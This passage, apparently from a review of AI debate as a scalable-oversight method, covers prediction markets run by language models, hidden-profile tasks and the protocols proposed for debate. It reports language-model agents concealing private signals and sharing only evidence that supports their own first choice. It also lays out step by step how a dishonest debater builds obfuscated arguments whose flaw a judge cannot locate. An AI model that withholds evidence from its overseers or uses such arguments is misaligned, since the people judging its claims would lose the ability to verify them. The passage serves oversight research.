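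Rewarding accuracy also requires someone to find out the answer eventually. Elections are decided within months, but developers want to use debate for questions that may never be resolved so clearly. They could reward agents for accuracy in training, on questions with known answers, and hope that the agents keep sharing evidence on other questions. The theorem also describes the end of an unlimited series of trades, while a debate may last only three rounds. Two debaters who each prefer to go second may reach the end of it with their evidence still unused.

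Debaters' one advantage over traders is that they can show evidence as well as state an estimate. Once one agent proves its bit, its opponent knows whether the two bits are equal, and once both agents do, the judge knows too. The agents could therefore settle the question easily if they had a reason to reveal their bits.

The lack of such a reason is the main problem markets and debates share. If a fact doesn't change the estimate by itself, neither a trader nor a debater expects to gain by being the first to reveal it. Asking about intermediate facts can help in both settings. The official could ask each agent how far its end of the bridge has sunk, and reward accurate answers separately from the final verdict. An agent with one survey could then be rewarded for disclosing it, even without knowing what the other survey shows.

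## Language models trading on private signals

Even when a question is separable, meaning that agents cannot all agree while the answer is still open, traders must infer what the others know from their trades. People often fail at this. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, used 4,076 small prediction markets to test whether language models do better. All the questions were separable, so in theory fully rational traders would reach the right price every time.

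### Three traders and three signals

Each market asked whether an invented company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three signals, A, B and C, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. Three traders took turns buying and selling shares that paid 1 if the answer was yes and nothing otherwise. A market lasted three, six or nine rounds, and the trading order was always the same.

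An automated market maker rewarded honest estimates, as in Hanson's design, but used a logarithmic rule instead of squared error. The prompts explained the rules and showed how various trades would change the price, so the models needed little arithmetic. Every trader knew which signals the others could see, but not their contents.

| Question | The answer is yes if | Each trader sees | Actual signals | Ideal prices, rounds 1 to 3 |
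|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | Its own signal | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Its own signal | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | All three are yes | Its own signal | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | The other two signals | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The ideal prices are the ones traders would set if each stated its honest estimate and knew that the others did too. On the easy question, trader 1 sees that A is yes. The answer is then yes unless B and C are both no, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.75. If A had been no, it would have set 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore tell that A is yes. It also sees that B is yes, so it raises the price to 1, and trader 3 leaves it unchanged.

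On the very hard question, trader 1 sees that B and C are both yes. The answer is then yes only if A is no, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. It would also have set 0.5 if B and C had differed, but 0 if both had been no, so the other traders can now rule out that both are no.

Trader 2 sees that A and C are yes but doesn't know B, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been no, trader 2 would have concluded from trader 1's price that B was yes. It would then have known all three signals and moved the price to 0 or 1. Trader 3 can therefore infer from the unchanged price that C is yes. It already sees that A and B are yes, so it now knows that all three are yes and moves the price to 0.

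This is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, which is often told with hats. Three girls wear red hats, and each sees the others' hats but not her own. Their teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she doesn't know the color of her own hat, and so does the second. The third can then work out that hers is red. When Galanis asked the models about this puzzle in separate sessions, they described it fairly accurately, but their messages during trading gave no sign that any of them had recognized it.

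The very hard question is separable, though this is not obvious. Galanis shows it with a test devised by Ostrovsky, in which each trader casts a number of votes that depends only on what it sees. A trader casts −1 if it sees two yes signals, +4 if it sees one of each, and −10 if it sees two no signals.

| Signals that are yes | Votes | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | No |
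| Two | +4, +4, −1 | +7 | Yes |
| One | +4, +4, −10 | −2 | No |
| None | −10, −10, −10 | −30 | No |

Suppose the traders all agreed on some estimate between 0 and 1, whatever they had seen. The gap between the true answer and that estimate would then average zero given what any one trader sees, and so would the gap multiplied by that trader's votes. The gap multiplied by the total of all traders' votes would also average zero. But the gap and the total are both positive when the answer is yes and both negative when it is no, so their product is always positive and cannot average zero. The traders therefore cannot all agree on such an estimate.

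### Stronger models make fewer confident mistakes

Galanis ran the first 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some teams consisted of three copies of one model and others were mixed. In the median market, the final price implied a probability for the correct answer of almost 1 on the easy and medium questions, 0.73 on the hard one and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, on the very hard one.

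Another 576 markets followed in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The table shows where prices ended in both months. The remaining markets ended in between.

| Question | Within 0.1 of the truth, January | April | Within 0.1 of one half, January | April | More than 0.9 from the truth, January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
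| Medium | 69% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 8% | 8% | 26% | 19% |
| Very hard | 19% | 17% | 38% | 66% | 30% | 10% |

The April models did better on the first three questions, although the gain on the hard one is small enough to be chance. Their perfect score on the medium question is less impressive because trader 3, who always has the last turn, sees a no that settles the answer by itself and doesn't have to infer anything from the other traders.

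The hard question has the same rule, but every trader holds a yes and none can settle the answer alone. Trader 1 has good news, yet it should lower the price to 0.25 from its starting value of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A trader that looked only at the direction of the move would take this as bad news, which may be one reason the models struggled.

On the very hard question, the April models were right no more often than the January models, but they were confidently wrong much less often, and two thirds of their markets ended near one half. The four January teams that scored highest on a general index of model ability showed the same pattern, with 9 percent of their markets confidently wrong and 56 percent near one half. Greater ability seems to have made the traders more cautious without helping them infer what the others knew.

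Staying near one half may have been reasonable, because trader 3 should lower the price to 0 only if it trusts that trader 2 would have moved the price had C been no. If it suspects that trader 2 left the price alone out of confusion, an estimate of one half makes sense. The final prices show that the teams failed to combine what they knew, but not which trader reasoned badly. A price near one half misleads a judge less than a confident error does, but the judge can't tell from it whether the traders lack the answer or could work it out by combining what they know.

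Galanis notes that people have similar limits. A 2015 experiment by Kneeland estimated that 93 percent of subjects acted rationally, but only 44 percent reasoned to a third level about other people's reasoning and 22 percent to a fourth. Benndorf and colleagues' workers also seemed to stop after a step or two. The results on the very hard question may not hold for the stronger models that developers have released since April.

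### Messages that did not help

In half of the January conditions, traders could post a public comment with each trade. The comments made no detectable difference to accuracy, and neither did longer markets or instructions to maximize profit over the whole market rather than in the current round. The experiment could have detected a fairly small average effect of comments, but it could have missed a modest effect of the instructions.

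In theory, none of these changes should matter, because rational traders would reach the right price anyway. But these traders often didn't, so honest messages could have helped them. On the very hard question, trader 1 only had to say that B and C were yes. Trader 2 already knew that A was yes, so it would have known the answer if it believed the message.

The traders mostly kept such facts out of their public comments, which averaged 40 words. They also wrote private explanations, which averaged 84. The difference is weak evidence of withholding, since explanations naturally take more words than comments, so Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed, omitted or misstated the trader's signal. Traders concealed more on the three harder questions than on the easy one.

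The models don't seem to have planned ahead when deciding how much of their signals to reveal. A trader might have good reason to keep quiet until its last turn, since revealing a signal earlier could help its rivals, and comments did reveal more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds. But they also revealed more in round 6 of markets that everyone knew would last nine rounds, and traders 1 and 2 were no more open on their own last turns. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 were always trader 3's turns, so its position may explain the pattern.

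The traders also did not profit from their secrecy. On average, each lost £46 of a £1,000 stake in play money, whereas ideal trading would have earned them £25 each.

In a further 1,728 markets, the models read a summary of the earlier findings before trading, including which trading position had been most profitable. This feedback did not improve their accuracy, just as general statistics had not helped the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The models also concealed more. The summary included the finding that public comments had no effect on accuracy, which may have given them less reason to be open.

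### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

These traders were competing for profit, and they knew who had which signal. In a hidden-profile task, by contrast, group members all want the right answer, and nobody tells them that they hold different facts. The facts they all have favor a wrong option, and they can find the right one only by combining facts that different members hold. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced these tasks in a 1985 study of human groups. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that these groups talked much more about shared facts than about unshared ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

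Arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose each of four people has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact all four know then comes up 76 percent of the time, and a fact only one knows, 30 percent. If the answer depends on two facts held by different people, both come up only 9 percent of the time.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has a shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that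 a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. None of these four private facts settles the choice alone, but together they rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up to North Hill.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. After discussion, agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time on average, while single agents that had all the facts from the start were right 80.7 percent of the time. The best model in discussion, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 percent, compared with 98 percent when it had every fact. On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, still below the 60.4 percent reached by people who had all the facts.

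To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4 to 93 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 98 percent, so the models could use the facts once they had them. The low starting scores may exaggerate the benefit, however, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55 percent on the full set of tasks.

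Asking agents to share information was much less effective than requiring it. On the three tasks that people had also tried, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 20 to 24 percent when agents were told to cooperate, 37 percent when they were told that they had different information, and 47 percent when they were told to share everything. A structured discussion required each agent, for two rounds, to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The three models tested this way scored between 73 and 80 percent on the 18 tasks, although the agents were not told that their information differed.

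Adding an opponent was less reliable. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks rose from 23 to 49 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to 31 percent. The dissenting agent had no special knowledge of what the others were leaving out. In the bridge case, the official would probably learn more by having each agent list what it had found before either recommended a verdict.

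### Agents that argue for their own first impression

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their main task, a hiring panel of five agents compares two candidates by counting positive findings. A shared briefing lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary panelist also has two private notes for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it counts four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. If five such panelists pooled their notes, they would count 11 for the stronger candidate and 8 for the weaker. In some versions, up to three panelists had enough notes to choose correctly alone.

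In each of three rounds, every agent announced a choice and could disclose one note. Mansuri and colleagues also asked each agent privately which candidate it would choose. This let them measure *c*, the rate at which agents that disagreed with the majority went along with it in public. They also define *a*, the rate at which such agents came to agree in private as well, and γ, the net rate at which open disagreement moved agents toward the right answer.

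In their mathematical model, when almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who privately hold the right answer by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

That share grows only if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, a correct minority can win over the group only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time.

As the model predicts, groups generally gained less from discussion the further *c* rose above this threshold. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnosis tasks, but it was unclear on a set of multi-step questions. Agents hid disagreement least on HiddenBench, where a private clue gave them a stronger reason to object. They hid it more often in the hiring task, where one note changes the count by only one.

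To test whether hiding disagreement caused the failures, Mansuri and colleagues replaced four models' public answers with the majority's answer, and discussion then barely helped. Replacing them with the agents' private answers helped only GPT-4o mini, an older model. The other three were already stating their private answers publicly, so hidden disagreement did not cause their failures.

Hidden facts seem to have been the larger problem for the newer models. Models that reason at length before answering mostly shared notes that supported their own choice and withheld notes that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o mini used the evidence less well but shared more of what the group needed, so it gained more from discussion. When Mansuri and colleagues switched off or reduced this reasoning in six of the newer models, all six gained more from discussion. The mathematical model underestimates how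 often groups recover from a wrong majority because it tracks only opinions. Many recoveries happened when private notes reached the group.

These agents behaved somewhat like debaters, although nobody had assigned them a side. Assigning sides would not necessarily bring out the missing notes. Suppose two ordinary panelists argued for the stronger candidate and three for the weaker, and each disclosed only the notes that helped their side. Counting the briefing, the judge would see five findings for the stronger candidate and six for the weaker, and would choose the weaker. If three panelists argued for the stronger candidate and two for the weaker, the count would be seven to five and the judge would choose correctly. A judge who knew that every panelist had three notes, and assumed that any hidden note favored the other side, would reach the full count of 11 to 8 for the stronger candidate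 with either split.

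## Errors hidden in long arguments

Sometimes the decisive fact is where a mistake is, and neither agent knows. Suppose the agent that argues for opening the bridge to trucks relies on a load calculation with a thousand steps. Both agents can tell the result is wrong because they have studied so many bridges, but they can't explain to the official how they can tell, and they can't find the faulty step. Neither is withholding anything, so it would not help the official to punish concealment or make both agents list everything they know.

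### Following an argument down to one claim

In the 2018 example about counting primes, one agent kept splitting its total in two, and the other said each time which half was wrong. Recursive debate applies this procedure to arguments in general. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims that together support it. Her opponent, Bob, picks a subclaim he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and they continue until they reach a subclaim the judge can check.

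*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might go when Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that calls a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up which version it runs.

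If every claim splits into ten and the argument is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one. To find a single error among them, Bob has to choose the right branch six times in a row. If he is guessing, he finds it in one debate out of a million.

### The 2020 experiments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments that continued the earlier work at OpenAI. People who knew physics debated physics questions in front of judges who did not. Many of the judges hired online were inattentive, so the researchers began to accept only those who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

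Barnes and Christiano kept changing the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win. Cross-examination made vague answers riskier. Some debaters made claims that were each true but misleading together, so a new rule let the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion. Others kept returning to the same question, so debaters began to lose a small part of their score for choosing the next subclaim.

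If a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, a dishonest debater who puts it at 99.99 percent will look better than an honest one 98 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore also replaced win-or-lose scoring with a rule under which debaters do best by stating their real estimates.

None of this stopped what they call obfuscated arguments. These are wrong arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, even though both may know that there is one. A bridge version of their example from formal logic shows how to build one. Alice wants to defend the false claim that the bridge can carry 40-tonne trucks. She picks something that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true, such as whether the west pier rests on bedrock, and makes two claims:

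1. The west pier rests on bedrock.
2. If the west pier rests on bedrock, the bridge can carry 40-tonne trucks.

Together these imply her conclusion, so at least one must be false. If the pier rests on bedrock, the second claim is false. Otherwise the first is false, and the second counts as true because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition holds and its conclusion fails. Alice then splits both claims in the same way, using other facts that nobody can settle, which gives four claims with one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and as far as either debater can tell, each is 99.9 percent likely to be true.

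The method is less exact in ordinary language. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that an honest debater might make. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every claim.

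### Why the judge cannot simply demand the flaw

The judge could rule against Bob unless he names the faulty step, but then obfuscated arguments win. The judge could instead rule against Alice whenever Bob insists there must be a flaw somewhere, but honest arguments would then lose too, because Bob can say that about any long argument. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very probably sound, and another who says it probably isn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

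Honest arguments in these debates were also long, and a single error could undermine them. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two arguments as trees. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already 20 to 30 claims. To favor the honest side at the bottom of a tree, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

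Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, checking 50 of them finds the error 5 percent of the time. People also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a judge is right about 99 percent of steps, a sound argument passes 100 checks only 37 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

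Sometimes an honest debater can explain why an argument is suspicious. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater might claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. To keep identifying which half of that claim is false as the range narrows, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which can be far harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater can explain that a factor is much harder to find than a flaw in the test would be. The judge can then count the dishonest debater's failure to find a flaw as evidence for the test, and give little weight to the honest debater's failure to find a factor.

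The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A reader of their report suggested holding a second debate about whether an argument looked obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may have only a feeling, gained from many physics problems, that one approach will get messy, and that this is hard to justify to a layperson. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

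Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search for a single error or robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Debaters who work in polynomial time can establish only what one written argument of manageable length could. That probably falls well short of PSPACE, the complexity class hoped for in the 2018 proposal.

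### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only polynomial effort to win, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of human judgments, however long the task is. They formalized one of the main theorems in Lean.

Their example is a model that drafts a legal contract. A human rater might read only a few sentences, however long the contract is. The model must be able to set out all its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. An honest opponent that can predict those judgments can then check every step and point to a bad one, so obfuscation no longer works.

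This saves the judge time, but the agents still have to write out the whole argument, which recursive debate was supposed to make unnecessary. If each claim split into ten subclaims, an argument six levels deep would have a million steps. For software, Alice would need to document how and why every piece of her code works and answer each plausible objection in advance.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theoretical paper on the judge's time, predicts that the number of checks the judge makes grows only logarithmically, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Its open problems include whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power or in debates between actual language models.

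### Estimating instead of locating

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. It works roughly as follows:

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates probabilities for those.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high or too low, and she gains if his new estimates agree with her.
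4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. At the last level, the judge's own verdict replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob tries to pick the false one and is wrong nine times out of ten. In this protocol, he instead gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, and his estimate for it is only 10 percentage points off. If she obfuscates in the same way again, his next estimate is at most one point off. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so she gains very little.

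Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly what she would earn by answering correctly. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small.

A long argument can be hard for an honest debater, Alice, to defend against a dishonest one, Bob. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. His claim implies that her conclusion is false, yet he gives each subclaim a 99 percent chance of being true, so for any one subclaim she can only show that his estimate is off by one percentage point.

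The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. When the conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows. For a given ρ, the protocol rejects arguments that are too fragile, whether they are true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a true argument makes the system less useful but not unsafe.

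The earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision instead uses the overall probability of each subclaim. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over many questions. Bob's best strategy also depends on Alice's, so developers would have to retrain Bob several times whenever Alice changes.

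### Counting papers

Chen, Li and Xun, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, later published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI agent doing social science. Suppose the debaters agree that an assumption is justified if a majority of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random without having read any of the papers, and his chance of finding a false claim is at least 17 in 66, or about one in four.

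If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim is enough to make her conclusion wrong, and a random check may find it only one time in 50. Under the protocol, Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses. A round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Under an agreed rule, such as majority vote, her answers must imply the claim.
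2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the next round is about that subclaim.
4. At the bottom level, the judge checks one claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

The measure in step 2 is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each subclaim *i* has a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The weights are chosen to make their total as small as possible, and that total is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob picks one subclaim, choosing subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims she got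 wrong form a sensitive set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

In the example, 66 papers each have a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 have none, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so their protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate. But its guarantee applies to every question, and Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does.

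The judge probably cannot tell at a glance whether a paper is correct, so the debaters have to break the argument down further. Suppose there are three levels, with 99 subclaims under each claim and the same pattern at every level. Bob then has to pick a false subclaim three times in a row. The table shows his chances of doing so when Alice's conclusion is wrong and she has made as few false claims as possible. The last column shows the number of separate debates needed for a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once.

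| Subclaims Alice says are true | Needed for her conclusion | Fewest false | Chance on one level | Chance over three levels | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | A majority | 50 | 1 in 2.0 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
| 66 | A majority | 17 | 1 in 3.9 | 1 in 59 | 174 |
| 50 | A majority | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 374,000 |
| 99 | All 99 | 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 | 2.9 million |

Holding 174 debates with one human judgment each requires far fewer judgments than checking all 970,299 claims at the bottom level. When all 99 subclaims have to be true, random debates are worse than checking everything. Even when only 66 have to be true, most single debates fail to expose a false conclusion from Alice, so training this way would seldom punish her for one.

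### How much checking is unavoidable

No other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Li and colleagues consider an argument *d* levels deep in which every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. They let an honest Bob and the judge work together, see the whole argument, and ask for *m* human judgments. Whatever method Bob and the judge use, some other pattern of judgments would reverse the conclusion while changing their chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρᵈ. To be right at least 95 percent of the time under both patterns, they need at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgments. For three levels, that is 53 judgments in the 66-paper example and 112,500 in the 50-paper one.

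The proof treats human judgment as a black box. Bob and the judge can learn what a person would say about a claim only by asking, and they learn nothing from the answer about any other claim. An error can therefore always be where they are least likely to look. Classical results in complexity theory get around such limits by using the internal workings of the computation, but nobody can inspect the internal workings of human judgment in this way.

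Real errors are probably less well hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that code reviewers can often guess from a program's structure where bugs are likely, even when they can't see one. A critic that has learned such patterns could find errors more reliably than random checks, although no theorem guarantees it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make use of a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice.

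In their protocol, Bob only does a calculation and draws a random number, so an ordinary program could take his place. The protocol relies more on robustness than on rivalry. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar conclusion by removing the opponent altogether. They show that one untrusted AI can prove its result to a much weaker verifier if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. For instance, if more than 5 percent of the answers are wrong, 59 random checks will find at least one wrong answer at least 95 percent of the time.

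Chen and colleagues require a full description of the computation in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice split her claims as the debate proceeds. Both methods fail on fragile arguments. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind works for all computations. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

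### Evidence that shares an error

Redundancy can make a fragile argument robust. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument has a stable version if enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment it needs. They warn that asking for more judgments is not enough to confirm this independence.

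Suppose each piece of evidence about the pin is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the official follows the majority. In the last column of the table, a shared error makes all the pieces wrong at once 2 percent of the time. The other errors are independent, and each piece is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall.

| Pieces of evidence | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, some shared errors |
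|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

When reports share errors, the failure rate never falls below 2 percent, however much evidence the official collects. This sharing could happen if every report relied on the same mislabeled drawing. Measuring how often single reports are wrong would not reveal the problem, because that rate is 10 percent whether or not the errors are shared.

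A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works through the extreme case in which all errors are shared and extra evidence achieves nothing. It also uses a standard formula for how much correlated evidence is worth. If the errors in any two of *s* pieces have correlation *r*, then by one measure the evidence is worth only

*s* / (1 + (*s* − 1)*r*)

independent pieces. With a correlation of just 0.01, that can never exceed 100. The writer does not work on debate and had no specialist check the post, but the calculation is sound. Shared errors seem especially likely when a single model supplies all the evidence. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same model, although a model could behave well until it had built up a good record.

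Shared errors do not weaken Bob's random checks in the 99-paper example if the judge can recognize them. When 17 papers are wrong for the same reason, Bob is as likely to pick one of them as he would be if their errors were unrelated. The checks fail when the judge cannot see the error in any of the papers, such as when all of them used a faulty instrument. Alice's count of supporting papers would then be accurate, but the majority would still be wrong.

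### Which arguments are robust enough

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument. Software may qualify if many overlapping tests cover the same behavior, though they could all miss a security hole that only one strange input triggers. Contracts look less promising because a single character can make one fail. The 2023 paper mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. A mathematical proof can also fail because of one lemma, though Lean's kernel would catch the error in a formal proof.

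The case for closing the bridge needs only three claims: the pin is cracked, nothing else would hold up the span, and trucks could break the pin. If any of these is false, checking one at random will find a false claim at least a third of the time. The case for keeping the bridge open may need every pin, weld and cable to be sound. Even if they all are, an honest Alice could lose with that argument because it is too fragile. She would have to find a less fragile one, perhaps based on repeated load tests with different instruments. This difficulty is probably common, since many safety claims are claims that nothing is wrong anywhere.

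Researchers disagree about how often a more robust argument exists. Chen and colleagues think redundancy could make many natural tasks robust. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments short or robust enough to verify. Neither view is based on a survey of real tasks, and Li and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and questions about long passages. Stronger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent in the smallest model, and the prover hardly changed during training. In one debate after training, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all the subclaims about a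 50 percent chance of being true.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, not merely to scale. But they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and they never ran the larger models needed to tell the two explanations apart. Their debates were shallow, and they built no test with deliberately hidden flaws. Since the models never learned to debate, the experiment could not show whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

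## Limits on what can be said and checked

An agent may know where the crack is and want to point it out, but be able to show only a few lines of a 4,000-page file. What the official learns then depends partly on the rules of the debate, which set how much each agent can show, who speaks last, whether an agent can change its answer, and how many claims the judge can check. Researchers have studied such rules mainly in simple games where all the evidence is genuine, so only the choice of evidence can mislead the judge.

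### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize digits from a few pixels chosen at random. A game went as follows:

1. Two debaters see the whole image, but the judge does not.
2. One debater names the correct digit, and the other names a wrong digit of its choice.
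3. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen four or six. They cannot misreport a pixel, and they may reveal only pixels with ink in them.
4. The judge picks whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

The judge recognized 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9 percent of games when the debaters chose the six pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one game, the liar claims that a 5 is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve. The honest debater responds with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink.

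In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The last two columns show how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | First to move | Liar not committed | Liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
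| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

The liar's commitment to a digit accounts for about half of the gain over random pixels when there are six pixels, and for more than two thirds when there are four. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble, but once the liar has named a digit, the honest debater only has to rule out that one. Commitment also makes the order of play matter less. With six pixels, the honest debater gains 14 percentage points by moving second if the liar is uncommitted, but only 3 if the liar is committed.

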